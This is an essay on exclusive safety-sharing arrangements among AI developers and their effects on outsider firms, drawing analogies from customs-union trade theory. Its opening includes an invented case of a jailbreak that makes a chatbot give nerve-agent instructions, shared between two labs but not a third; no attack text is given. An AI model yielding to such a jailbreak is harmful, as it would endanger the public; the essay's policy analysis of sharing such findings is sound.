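# Exclusive safety-sharing arrangements among AI developers and their effects on outsiders

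## What selective safety sharing is and whom it leaves out

In a selective sharing arrangement, some AI developers agree to give each other safety material that they withhold from others. Safety material is anything that helps a company make its models less dangerous, such as reports of threats and vulnerabilities, tests, software tools and research findings. The best-known arrangement runs through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

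Suppose a researcher at one developer finds a jailbreak, a string of text that makes the company's chatbot give instructions it would normally refuse to give, in this case for a nerve agent. The company fixes its model and sends the string to a second developer under a sharing agreement, and the second developer fixes its model the same day. A third developer's chatbot has the same flaw, but nobody tells that developer because it has no agreement with the other two, so its chatbot can still be made to give the instructions.

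The example is invented, but some flaws do affect many companies' models at once. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that, although eight of them coordinate with other organisations in some form, the recipients of a report do not pass it on by default. Whoever discovered the flaw has to write to each affected company separately. A judgement of the two companies' arrangement can therefore depend on what it is compared with. The third company has lost no information compared with a world where developers tell each other nothing, but it has lost a warning compared with one where the finder alerts everyone.

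The two companies that exchange the string are members. The third is an outsider, meaning a developer that builds comparable systems but is not in the arrangement. (A firm that only builds an app on top of somebody else's model does not count.) Overall risk is the chance that at least one developer, member or outsider, causes a serious accident or misuse. If the three companies' accidents are independent of each other, and $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are their separate chances of having one, then overall risk is

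$$R = 1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1-p_3)$$

Some made-up numbers show why the outsider matters so much. Give each company a 2% risk, and overall risk is about 5.9%. If the two members share what they know and halve their own risk to 1%, overall risk drops to about 4%. But if the outsider then hurries to keep up with them and its risk rises from 2% to 4%, overall risk is back at 5.9% and the members' improvement has bought the world nothing. (Real accidents would not be fully independent, since a jailbreak that works on all three models hands an attacker all three at once.)

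### Four kinds of safety material

Threat and vulnerability reports are the kind of safety information in the example above. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks, poisoned training data, and information about who is attacking and how among the things its members exchange. A company can withhold such a report without effort because it is a short file that few people have seen. The advantage does not last, because an outsider may find the same flaw by chance and, as Longpre and colleagues point out, many jailbreaks end up on social media. Members mostly gain time, which is why *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), a paper on competition law, compares AI threats to cyberattacks and argues for sharing information about them in real time.

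An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves, so that developers can judge its risk. For example, a set of laboratory questions might show whether a model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus. Developers can hold evaluations back for years, for legitimate reasons. The questions are a rough guide to the dangerous subject, and if a developer trained its model on them, the results would mean little. Even governments find it hard to decide how much detail to share with each other. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), on exchanges among state-run AI safety institutes, puts detailed evaluation methods in a "gray area". It also warns that an institute could damage its relations with the developer by sharing some test results unilaterally.

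Safety tools are software, such as a program that reads each request to a chatbot and blocks the ones about building weapons. A company can use such a program in public and keep the code to itself indefinitely, because outsiders see only that certain requests fail. The company can therefore choose whether to share it. Raj reports in *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir* that the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of 37 organisations around the chipmaker Nvidia, plans instead to build and share open-source security tools.

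Research findings are the hardest safety material to keep private. A finding might be that a certain way of training makes a model less likely to lie to its users, which any researcher can easily remember and take to a new employer. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that intellectual property rights can restrict such knowledge for a while, but that it ultimately influences practice across a field where people have historically posted their papers and code openly. Companies still leave some safety work unpublished. One contributor to an online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, guesses that managers would more readily show such work to rival labs than to the public, because doing so poses less risk to the company's image. If so, a closed channel may sometimes carry findings that would otherwise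 have stayed inside one company. Sharing findings can also cause capability spillover, in which safety material helps the recipient build a more powerful model.

### Public goods and club goods

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for everyone else, and excludable if its owner can keep people out. The examples in the table come from Blomquist and colleagues.

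| | The owner can keep others out | Nobody can keep others out |
|---|---|---|
| Use leaves less for others | Private good: an oil reserve | Common good: fish in the ocean |
| Use leaves as much for others | Club good: a satellite network | Public good: a stable climate |

A jailbreak report is a non-rival good, because ten companies can use it to repair their models as well as one can. A member that sent it to an outsider would therefore lose none of its own protection. Any harm to the member would come from helping a competitor or from the risk of a leak. Because the member can also withhold the report, it is a club good for as long as it stays secret, and publishing it makes it a public good.

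Unlike the report itself, the low overall risk it helps to produce is a public good from the start, because nobody can confine the effects of a serious AI accident to the customers of the company that caused it. Outsiders benefit when members have fewer accidents, even if members tell them nothing, and members suffer when an outsider has an accident. Blomquist and colleagues describe this as a weakest-link problem and compare it to disease control, where an outbreak in one place can spread to any country.

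There is a decent argument for sharing safety information only within a group. A company that pays for safety research bears the whole cost while everyone shares the benefit, so each company has a reason to spend too little and wait for the others. Sharing only with contributors weakens that incentive. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, the Forum asks its members to commit to at least three years of financial support. Some secrecy also serves safety directly. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, recommends access tiers, handling rules and restrictions on use to keep sensitive information among appropriate participants. But a closed channel shuts out both the criminal who would use a jailbreak and the rival developer who would fix its model against it.

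### How an arrangement reaches an outsider

Exclusion most obviously harms outsiders by denying them the shared material, because an outsider that misses a warning keeps a flaw it could have repaired. Outsiders may still get some of the information, however. Meserole (2026), the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that the organisation publishes information about frontier capabilities, risks and safety practices on its website and keeps a private channel for capabilities, vulnerabilities and threat intelligence. Presumably an outsider can learn from the website that a class of attack exists without seeing the particular string that defeats its model. That could change, since the Forum's *Progress Update* announced a plan in February 2026 to try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers.

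An arrangement can also change an outsider's competitive position, even if the outsider would have had no use for the material. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes the mechanism using several companies racing to build a similar system, where each place in the race is worth more than the one after it. If one company speeds up by spending less on safety, its expected place improves and everyone else's gets worse, which gives the others a reason to cut their own safety spending to catch up.

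By the same reasoning, a sharing agreement could set off the reaction even if no member cuts corners. Two members that split the cost of a safety test have staff and money left over to work faster. The outsider pays for the whole test alone, falls behind, and can recover some ground by testing less. Its incentive to do so depends on how much the members save and how much being first is worth. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the value of being first is an assumption. Latecomers in many markets do better than pioneers, and if AI is like that, developers have less reason to race. They also cite work on research races suggesting that a front-runner with a large lead has less incentive to trade safety for speed. An arrangement that gave its members a large lead might therefore make them more careful and the outsider less careful.

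Sometimes the sharing is intended to affect a competitor. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* describes how the three companies use the Forum to exchange information about adversarial distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a rival's model against the rival's terms of service. The companies' stated worry is partly about safety, since a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, and partly about money. US officials estimate that the practice costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. When this sharing works, an outsider that relies on distillation is harmed by losing a cheap source of training data, rather than by missing a warning about a jailbreak.

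The remaining way these arrangements can affect outsiders is through customers and regulators. If a bank will buy only from developers that pass the group's tests, or a government writes those tests into law, an outsider has to meet a standard it did not help draft. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary, but its text allows for its measures to become law or regulation later, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The signatories have since committed to setting minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Members can also influence regulators less formally. A Frontier Model Forum brief on information sharing (2026) describes developers voluntarily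 briefing government agencies on new threats, on terms both sides agree to. An agency that hears mostly from members will tend to learn to measure risk the way they do.

Holding an outsider to someone else's standard does not necessarily hurt the outsider or the public. A small developer may welcome a ready-made test that it could not have afforded to design, and pressure from buyers may make the developer safer. The test becomes a problem if it suits the members' products or if only large companies can afford to run it.

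### The arrangements of 2023 to 2026 and who is outside them

The dates below for the Frontier Model Forum come from its news list, except for its founding date, which comes from a copy of the announcement on Longterm Wiki.

- 26 July 2023: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announce the Frontier Model Forum.
- 20 May 2024: Amazon and Meta join it.
- 28 March 2025: The Forum announces its members' agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.
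- April 2026: News reports reveal that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are sharing data on adversarial distillation.
- May 2026: Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let a US government centre test their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiate similar deals, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports.
- 27 July 2026: Nvidia and 36 others launch the Open Secure AI Alliance.
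- 15 September 2026: OpenAI says it is working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).
- 29 September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia sign the White House Accord.
- November 2026: Ten AI companies sign the Paris call for AI safety and security, which covers independent testing, early warnings and common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

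Of these, the Forum's agreement fits the definition of selective sharing best. The May 2026 deals send models to a government, not to rivals. The Alliance wants to share its tools openly, and the Paris call remains open to new signatories. The other arrangements belong on the list because they affect who takes part in testing and who helps write the standards.

The Frontier Model Forum had six members in mid-2025: the four founders, Amazon and Meta. It did not include xAI (Elon Musk's AI company), Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada, or DeepSeek and the other Chinese developers. OpenAI has publicly accused DeepSeek of the kind of copying that the Forum's members are pooling data to detect. Applicants must already have published guidelines for managing serious risks and must show that their safety reviews can delay or stop a release. These rules would exclude developers with weak safety practices,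 which might have the most to learn from the members' material.

Who counts as an outsider also varies by arrangement. Microsoft belongs to both the Forum and the Alliance, but its chief executive attended the White House meeting without signing the Accord. Google and Meta are in the Forum and signed the Accord, but neither had signed the Paris call when Canada announced its support. Some companies stay out by choice. Four days before Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, signed the Accord, ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reported that he had rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. Companies that turn down an invitation probably expect to manage without the shared material, which may not be true of companies that the members would not admit.

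Nobody appears to have measured how any of these arrangements affected a developer outside it. Doing so would be hard because members exchange the material in confidence, the full text of the Forum's agreement is not public, and serious accidents are too rare to count and compare. The available evidence is indirect. Economists have studied, in theory and in trade statistics, what happens to countries outside a trade bloc. Other researchers have built mathematical models of AI races and run laboratory experiments on racing and exclusion. Nuclear operators, cybersecurity firms and online platforms run their own closed safety groups, with records that outsiders can examine. Experts have given their views on what AI developers could safely share, and courts and competition authorities have had to decide when rivals may cooperate.

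## Trade theory: who gains and loses when some countries favour each other

A preferential trade agreement is a treaty that lowers trade barriers among its signatories but not toward other countries. In a free trade area, one form of this, members abolish tariffs (taxes on imports) on each other's goods, while each keeps its own tariffs on goods from other countries. Members of a customs union also abolish tariffs on each other's goods, but they charge outsiders a common tariff. In both, members give each other something they withhold from outsiders, as AI developers do in a selective sharing arrangement. Economists have argued about who gains and who loses from preferential trade agreements since before the Second World War.

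*The Customs Union Issue* (Viner, 1950) showed that abolishing some tariffs does not necessarily make the world better off, even if abolishing all of them would. An agreement to remove tariffs between members can cause trade creation, in which a member replaces its own costly production with cheaper goods from a partner. It can also cause trade diversion, in which a member stops buying from the cheapest outside supplier and buys from a more expensive partner because the partner pays no tariff. Agreements cover many products and usually do both, so Viner concluded that there is no general answer to whether they do good or harm.

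### One product and three countries

Suppose country A needs steel. Its own mills can make a tonne for 50, mills in country B for 40, and mills in country C for 30. The numbers are invented, but Panagariya's survey of the theory, *Preferential Trade Liberalization*, uses the same set-up to explain Viner. Each country's cost per tonne stays the same however much it produces, sellers charge what the steel costs them, and A's buyers choose whatever is cheapest after tax. The table gives the price of a tonne in A before and after A forms a union with B.

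| Tariff | Stage | From A | From B | From C | A buys from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Before the union | 50 | 80 | 60 | A |
| 100% | After the union | 50 | 40 | 60 | B |
| 50% | Before the union | 50 | 60 | 45 | C |
| 50% | After the union | 50 | 40 | 45 | B |

With the 100% tariff, the union creates trade. A's buyers save 10 a tonne, and neither A's treasury nor C loses anything, because A was importing no steel before the union. C could still supply the steel more cheaply than B does, but Viner approved of the change as "a shift from a high-cost to a lower-cost point".

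With the 50% tariff, the same union diverts trade. A's buyers used to pay 45 for steel from C, of which 30 went to C and 15 to A's treasury. They now pay 40 to B. The buyers gain 5 a tonne and the treasury loses 15, so the country as a whole loses 10, and C loses the sale. If $P_B$ and $P_C$ are the two countries' costs and $t$ is the tariff per tonne, the change for A is

$$(P_C + t - P_B) - t = -(P_B - P_C)$$

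The tariff cancels out, so it affects whether buyers switch but not how much the switch costs. In this example, a tariff below a third leaves C the cheapest source even after the union, so nothing changes. Between a third and two-thirds, the union diverts trade, and above two-thirds it creates trade. Whether the union does good or harm therefore depends on how high A's tariff was to begin with. *Preferential Arrangements and Regional Issues in Trade Policy*, a textbook chapter, draws from this kind of analysis the rules of thumb that a union is likely to bring more benefit when its members' tariffs were high beforehand and when it is large, since a large union is more likely to contain the cheapest producer.

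Panagariya explains two corrections that later economists made to Viner. James Meade pointed out in 1955 that the difference in cost matters as well as the amounts of trade created and diverted. Diverting 1,000 tonnes of steel to a partner whose costs are higher by 1 per tonne wastes 1,000. Creating 100 tonnes of trade with a partner whose costs are lower by 20 per tonne saves 2,000, which outweighs that loss even though ten times as much steel was diverted.

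Franz Gehrels and Richard Lipsey then showed that a union can leave its members better off even if it only diverts trade, because buyers respond to the lower price by buying more. Suppose A was buying 100 tonnes from C under the 50% tariff. Switching to B wastes 1,000. If demand follows a straight line, A's purchases would have to grow to 500 tonnes for the benefit of the extra steel to cover that waste, which is a lot to expect from a price cut of 5. Switching does little harm when the partner's costs are close to the outsider's. If B's costs were 31 instead of 40, the waste would be only 100 and the price would fall much further, so purchases of about 115 tonnes would be enough.

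### What happens to the outsider

In the steel example, C loses its sales but no money, because its mills were selling at cost and the example assumes their workers and furnaces can earn as much elsewhere. The example was built to show what happens to A, and it leaves out most of what could hurt an outsider.

The example is more realistic if costs rise with output. Suppose B can supply only part of A's steel at a reasonable cost and C still supplies the rest. The price in A stays at 45 because buyers still need some taxed steel from C, so A's buyers gain nothing. B's mills no longer pay the tax but can charge the same 45, so they keep the 15 a tonne that used to go to A's treasury. Panagariya shows that in this case A loses, B gains, and the world loses the extra cost of making some of the steel in B instead of C.

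If C's costs also rise with output, C loses as well. Gottfried Haberler asserted in 1937 that countries left out of a preference must lose, and the textbook chapter *The essential economics of preferential liberalization* explains why. If the tariff is a flat 15 and the union pushes the price in A down from 45 to 42, C's mills must match the new price and still pay the tariff, so they keep 27 a tonne instead of 30. At 27 some of their steel is not worth making, so they sell less. B's mills keep 42 a tonne and sell more. If B was also importing from C and now favours A's goods, C suffers a similar loss in B's market.

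Members gain some of what the outsider, C, loses, because they pay less for what they still import from it. *Preferential Arrangements and Regional Issues in Trade Policy* compares this effect with that of a fall in the members' demand for C's goods. Trade creation does not have this effect, because it replaces the members' own production rather than C's. Trade statistics are needed to tell how large these losses have been in practice.

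### A union that harms nobody

Kemp and Wan (1976), in *An elementary proposition concerning the formation of customs unions*, proved that any group of countries can form a customs union that leaves no country worse off, inside or outside. Kemp had stated the result in 1964, and Michihiro Ohyama published a proof in 1972. In Kemp and Wan's proof, the union adjusts its tariff on outsiders so that trade with them stays the same, whereas Viner's analysis holds the tariff fixed and lets that trade change.

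In the proof, the members choose a common tariff that keeps the total quantities they buy from and sell to outsiders the same as before the union. Outsiders then trade as much as before at the same prices, so the union does not affect them. The members also abolish the tariffs on each other. Together they have the same factories, workers and outside goods as before, so they could still produce and consume exactly what they did. Wherever their costs differ, free trade among them lets them do better.

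Some members could still lose from the change in prices, so the others have to compensate them. Konishi, Kowalczyk and Sjöström (2003), in *Free Trade, Customs Unions, and Transfers*, use a rule that Earl Grinols proposed in 1981. Let $m_i$ be the list of quantities that member $i$ imported before the union, counting exports as negative, and let $p$ be the list of prices inside the union. The union pays each member

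$$T_i = p \cdot m_i$$

and a member for which this is negative pays in. What a country consumes is what it produces plus what it imports on balance, so with this payment every member can afford everything it used to consume. The union has the money, too. If $p^*$ is the list of prices at which outsiders trade, its tariff revenue is $(p-p^*)\cdot\sum m_i$. The members' trade with outsiders balances, which means that $p^*\cdot\sum m_i=0$, so the revenue equals the sum of the payments.

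In the steel example, A could protect C by cutting its tariff on C's steel from 15 to 10 a tonne when it forms the union with B. Steel from either country then costs 40 in A. C can keep selling its 100 tonnes, and B supplies only the extra steel that A's buyers want at the lower price. The buyers save 5 on each of C's tonnes, the treasury loses the same 5, and the extra steel is a clear gain. Panagariya argues more generally that the tariff on outsiders has to fall, since the union would take trade away from them at the old tariff.

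Kemp and Wan proved that a union can be harmless to outsiders, but real unions may still harm them. *Regionalism and the Rest of the World*, subtitled "The Irrelevance of the Kemp-Wan Theorem", criticises commentators who use the theorem to discuss how actual agreements affect outsiders. It also argues that an outsider's welfare depends more closely on what it imports than on its share of the members' markets. Konishi and colleagues acknowledge that the right tariff is hard to calculate, because members would have to forecast how their trade with outsiders will change and then work out which tariffs would reverse that change. Members also have little selfish reason to do this.

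The original theorem assumes that outsiders do not change their tariffs in response to the union. *On the Interpretation of the Kemp/Wan Theorem* (Richardson, 1995) gives an example in which outsiders set their tariffs to their own best advantage and the union cannot make its members jointly better off. *A Second Elementary Proposition Concerning the Formation of Customs Unions* (Kemp and Shimomura, 2001) proves that the original conclusions still hold when some outsiders set their tariffs this way, so whether the theorem holds depends largely on which responses are allowed. *The Kemp-Wan Proposition under Increasing Returns to Scale and Oligopolistic Competition*, also by Kemp and Shimomura, extends the theorem to industries with a few large firms and costs that fall with scale. Those conditions describe AI development better than the standard model's many small firms.

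Raimondos-Møller shows that a group of countries can gain without discriminating against outsiders. By coordinating changes to tariffs that apply equally to everyone and compensating each other, members can make themselves better off while leaving outsiders neither better nor worse off.

### The legal rule

World trade law requires less than Kemp and Wan's theorem makes possible. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty behind today's World Trade Organization (WTO), normally requires a country to treat imports from all other signatories alike. Its Article XXIV makes an exception for free trade areas and customs unions. According to the WTO's *Article XXIV*, their purpose should be to ease trade among members and "not to raise barriers to the trade of other contracting parties". In a free trade area, no member may charge outsiders higher duties than it did before.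 A customs union's common duties may not be higher "on the whole" than its members' earlier duties. Members must also remove barriers on substantially all trade among themselves and notify the other signatories. Under an Understanding of 1994, members should also, "to the greatest possible extent", avoid harming other countries' trade.

The binding part of Article XXIV governs the barriers that outsiders face, whereas Kemp and Wan held the amount of trade with outsiders constant. If A and B signed a free trade agreement that left A's 50% tariff on C unchanged, they would comply with the article, but C would still lose all its sales. Konishi and colleagues note that a customs union can comply whether its trade with outsiders rises or falls.

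### From steel to safety tests

Everything above except the steel prices comes from published trade theory. Applying it to AI developers is an argument by analogy. Some work on AI agreements discusses trade for a different purpose. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals to use trade to reward countries for signing a safety treaty, whereas Viner asked what happens to everyone else once some parties have agreed to favour each other. The table shows one way to apply his question to AI developers.

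| Trade theory (published) | Safety sharing (analogy) |
|---|---|
| Steel that countries make at different costs | Safety tests that organisations run with different accuracy |
| A tariff on imported steel | The trouble of using somebody else's test, such as contracts, security checks and delay |
| Country C, the cheapest supplier | An outside evaluator, or the maker of an open tool |
| Kemp and Wan: trade with outsiders stays the same | Outsiders keep everything they received before |
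| Article XXIV: no higher barriers to outsiders | Members put no new restrictions on what outsiders can get |

Suppose a developer tests whether its chatbot would help somebody grow a dangerous virus, and the test misses 50 of every 100 dangerous answers. A second developer has a test that misses 40, and an independent evaluator has one that misses 30. The first developer relies on its own test because it does not want strangers handling its unreleased model. It then signs a sharing agreement with the second developer and adopts that developer's test, which reduces the missed answers from 50 to 40. This gain is the counterpart of trade creation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a reason to expect such gains, although it does not use Viner's terms. Many governance tasks require technical research and a share of a limited computing budget,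 so frontier developers could save effort by sharing information about them.

Now suppose the first developer had been using the independent evaluator despite the trouble. Its new partner's test is free and doesn't require vetting an unfamiliar organisation, so the developer drops the evaluator, and the number of missed answers rises from 30 to 40. This is the counterpart of trade diversion, and it may also affect other developers. An evaluator that loses a large client may no longer be able to keep its test up to date for the others. Similarly, if members stop reporting bugs in an open-source filter because the group has built its own, the open filter becomes worse for everyone who still relies on it. Microsoft, a member of both the Frontier Model Forum and the Open Secure AI Alliance, could in principle move engineers from one to the other.

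*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) raises a similar concern. If governments set up a joint international project for safety research, it might draw researchers away from the companies building the most advanced models, where they can best learn how those models work. The paper suggests dual appointments as a remedy. The project would divert people rather than purchases, but in both cases an arrangement meant to improve safety takes something away from where it was doing more good.

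The analogy is imperfect because C is a seller and loses customers. An AI developer outside a sharing arrangement may lose users for a tool it has published, but it mostly stands to lose as a recipient, because it does not get the jailbreak report or the test. The argument in *Regionalism and the Rest of the World* seems apt for such an outsider, and the relevant measure is what the outsider receives.

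Kemp and Wan's theorem is also most useful here, because it suggests a practical test. Suppose the future members of a group have been publishing 20 security findings a year. If they keep publishing those 20 and exchange only additional findings in private, outsiders still receive everything they received before. A rule modelled on Article XXIV would be weaker, since it would only forbid members to tighten their publication policies. Their researchers might then write up findings for the private channel first and run out of time for the public version, and the number published could drop to 12 without any change in policy. One could count what the Frontier Model Forum's members published before and after their sharing agreement of March 2025, although a change in the count could have other causes.

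Members could meet the stricter standard more easily than a customs union can, because they would only have to keep publishing rather than calculate a tariff. But nobody can observe which findings they would have published without the agreement. Publishing 20 findings a year may also become less valuable as the number of attacks grows.

### Where the comparison fails

Unlike steel, a safety test is non-rival, so a member can share its test with a partner without taking anything from an outsider. A developer can also adopt its partner's test and keep using the independent evaluator's, and the two together will probably catch more than either alone. Diversion can happen only because other resources are scarce, such as staff time, computing power and the weeks before a release. It should be a bigger danger with evaluations that use a lot of these resources than with jailbreak reports, which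 take little time to read.

Knowledge is also harder than steel to keep inside a bloc. Baldwin (2014), in *Multilateralising 21st Century Regionalism*, argues that trade creation and diversion have become poor guides even to trade agreements, because recent agreements deal largely with investment, services, regulations and intellectual property. Governments find it difficult to discriminate in these areas because it is hard to define the nationality of a firm or an idea in a way that nobody can get around. His objection applies more to research findings than to jailbreak strings, which a company can email to a list of approved recipients.

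Some agreements even help outsiders directly. *The essential economics of preferential liberalization* gives the example of the euro, which spared Japanese exporters the cost of dealing separately in francs, marks and lire, though Japan had no part in the currency. Similarly, if AI developers agreed on a common format for reporting flaws and published it, an outsider could learn one format instead of several.

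Another difference is that a tariff raises revenue, while the hours a developer's lawyers spend on a contract with an outside evaluator do not. Trade diversion makes A poorer because its buyers choose by prices that include the tariff. Steel from C costs them 45, but it costs the country only 30, since the other 15 goes to its own government. Maggi, Mrázová and Neary use the term "red-tape barriers" for trade barriers that governments create but that bring in no revenue or profit for anyone. *The essential economics of preferential liberalization* shows that members always gain by removing such barriers among themselves, and outsiders still lose. If the 15 on C's steel were paperwork instead of a tax, A would really be spending 45 a tonne before the union and 40 after it. It would save 5 instead of losing 10, and C would still lose the sale. So if the members of a safety-sharing arrangement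 say that it works well for them, they are probably right, but that is no evidence about how outsiders are doing.

However, a hidden loss can still arise in another way. A developer bears all the inconvenience of working with an outside evaluator, but it would bear only part of the harm if its chatbot helped somebody start an epidemic. It may therefore choose its partner's weaker test for convenience, even though the stronger one would make the public safer. Like A's treasury, the public then loses while somebody else benefits.

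In trade theory, members of a preferential trade agreement can gain from an outsider's loss because they buy its goods more cheaply. But a serious accident at an outside AI developer could also harm the members of a safety-sharing arrangement. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, assumes that if developers built AI at or above human level without adequate safety measures, it would pose risks to human survival that nobody could escape. On that assumption, members have a selfish reason to help outsiders develop AI safely. They also compete with outsiders for customers, and the trade analogy doesn't show which motive is stronger.

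It also follows that the prices and costs in Viner's accounts are the wrong things to add up. Overall risk is more suitable. When each developer's own risk is small and the accidents are independent, the change in overall risk is roughly the sum of the separate changes:

$$\Delta R \approx \Delta p_1 + \Delta p_2 + \Delta p_3$$

If two members each cut their risk by half a percentage point but stop publishing material that an outsider relied on, a one-point rise in the outsider's risk cancels the combined gain. As with Meade's correction to Viner, the sizes of the gains and losses matter, not just the number of developers who gain or lose.

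Trade and safety-sharing also differ in whether including everyone is best. In the standard model of trade, no union does better for the world than free trade among all countries. Konishi and colleagues prove that at least one member of any harmless union would rather go straight to worldwide free trade, provided that countries compensate each other for losses from changed prices. Sharing all safety material with everyone is not necessarily best, since some of it would help an attacker. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests restricting membership of a joint safety project, partly because participants with access to advanced models could copy them. Excluding somebody can therefore benefit the world by making it safer, whereas exclusion never benefits the world in Viner's example.

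Finally, capability spillover might make a developer more dangerous, whereas cheaper steel does not make A more dangerous to its neighbours. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), which is about cooperation between states, warns that work on safety can advance AI capabilities in general or those of one rival. If that happens among companies, an outsider can be worse off even when it receives everything it did before, because its competitors are stronger. Kemp and Wan's guarantee holds only if outsiders are affected through trade alone, so it fails once the members' progress pressures an outsider to hurry.

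*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) presents a relevant mathematical model, though it concerns the price of computing power. In the model, cheaper computing can make AI development safer or less safe, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster as developers use more of it. For many values of the model's parameters, a subsidy does more good if it goes to the less safety-conscious developer, because its more careful rival will not give up as much safety to keep pace. Subsidising a developer that is much more careful than the rest often improves safety, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful can reduce it.

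A sharing arrangement that saves its members money is somewhat like a subsidy, and the Frontier Model Forum admits only companies that have already published safety guidelines. Under the model, there are some grounds for optimism if those companies are much more careful than outsiders, but the savings could do harm if they are only a little more careful. The comparison is loose because a shared safety test improves safety more directly than cheap computing does. The paper also leaves the question of when sharing productivity-raising insights would promote safety to future research.

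## Theory of whether a closed group admits outsiders or hardens

In the steel example, country C loses its sales as long as it stays outside the union, so the total harm depends on whether A and B let it in after a year or keep it out permanently.

Economists began arguing about this around 1990, when worldwide talks on cutting tariffs had broken down and the United States was making separate deals with its neighbours. In 1991 the trade economist Jagdish Bhagwati asked whether trade blocs would be "building blocks" of worldwide free trade or "stumbling blocks" to it. *Big-Think Regionalism* (Baldwin, 2008) surveys the dispute that followed. Bhagwati and Paul Krugman worried that blocs would undermine the worldwide talks, while Larry Summers thought blocs were as likely to speed up the opening of trade worldwide as to slow it down. Baldwin thinks Summers was closer to the truth, because the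 talks succeeded in 1994 even though blocs were spreading. Bhagwati still disagreed in a 2008 book, excerpted in *Strong Words from Bhagwati about Preferential Trade* (2008), where he wrote that politicians sign preferential agreements in the mistaken belief that they are pursuing free trade.

Krishna (2005), in *Preferential Trade Agreements*, quotes a fuller version of Bhagwati's question, which is whether trade blocs will keep expanding until they include every country or will split the world economy, and whether they will get closer to free trade than talks among all countries would. Both parts apply to AI developers, since a selective sharing arrangement might grow to include every developer but take longer to do so than an open arrangement would have.

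### Why outsiders apply

Baldwin's domino theory, first published in 1993, starts with a country that has chosen to stay out of a bloc. Its exporters want it to join for better access to the bloc's markets, while firms that compete with imports want it to stay out. Baldwin assumes that an industry's political influence grows with its size, and that the two sides are about evenly matched.

Suppose the bloc then takes in a new member or removes more of its internal barriers. Exporters in a country that had chosen to stay out now lose more by being outside, so they lobby harder to join. Firms that oppose joining may lobby harder too, but exporters are usually bigger because they sell both at home and abroad, so the government changes its mind and applies. If it gets in, the countries still outside lose more from being excluded, and another may apply. This continues until every remaining outsider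 prefers to stay out.

Something similar could happen inside an AI company. Suppose a bank starts asking its suppliers whether they receive a group's vulnerability reports. Sales staff at a company outside the group will want to join, while its lawyers and some researchers may not want to share the company's own findings. The sales staff's case gets stronger each time a competitor joins.

The theory explains why outsiders apply but not why members would accept them. Baldwin deliberately left out the members' decision because he thought they usually had political reasons to say yes. His survey describes a 1996 model by Sang-Seung Yi that includes it. In that model, countries keep joining until there is worldwide free trade if anyone may join, but members stop the process earlier if their consent is required and they care only about how tariffs affect their own welfare.

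Yi's version seems closer to the situation of AI companies, which might admit a rival to please regulators but have no foreign policy to pursue and a strong interest in profit. A rejected applicant can also seek partners elsewhere. In *Contagious FTAs*, Baldwin and Jaimovich describe excluded countries signing new agreements to make up for the discrimination. A developer outside the Frontier Model Forum might similarly turn to the Open Secure AI Alliance.

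### Why members may refuse

In *Regionalism and Multilateralism*, Krishna (1998) shows that a preferential agreement can make worldwide free trade politically impossible even if governments would have accepted it before the agreement. Baldwin gives a simple version of the model with three countries and one firm in each. Every firm sells in all three countries, and each government cares only about its own firm's profit.

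The following example uses invented numbers in his formulas. Production costs nothing, the price in each country is 100 minus the number of units sold there, and the tariff is 20 a unit. Each firm sells the quantity that maximizes its profit, taking the other firms' sales as given. The table shows what the firms earn.

| Situation | A's firm | B's firm | C's firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every country taxes all imports | 1,675 | 1,675 | 1,675 |
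| A and B stop taxing each other | 2,025 | 2,025 | 1,425 |
| A also signs an agreement with C | 2,425 | 1,625 | 1,625 |
| Nobody taxes imports | 1,875 | 1,875 | 1,875 |

At the start, all three governments would vote for free trade because it would raise each firm's profit by 200. After A and B sign their agreement, both would vote against free trade because it would cut each of their firms' profits by 150. Their firms sell tariff-free in each other's countries while C's firm still pays the tariff, and free trade would end this advantage. With a tariff of $t$, a member's firm earns $3t^2/8$ more than it would under free trade, so in this version members always refuse free trade.

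Krishna also concludes that agreements which divert trade are more likely to win political support. He explains in his slides, *Preferential Trade Agreements*, that with diversion both partners' firms can gain at the expense of outsiders, whereas without it one partner's firms gain largely what the other's lose. Krishna (2012) gives an example in *Preferential Trade Agreements and the World Trade System*. Ernesto Zedillo, a former president of Mexico, said that the North American agreement let Mexican exporters take business from their competitors, and that Mexico would have been "quite happy" for the United States to stop there.

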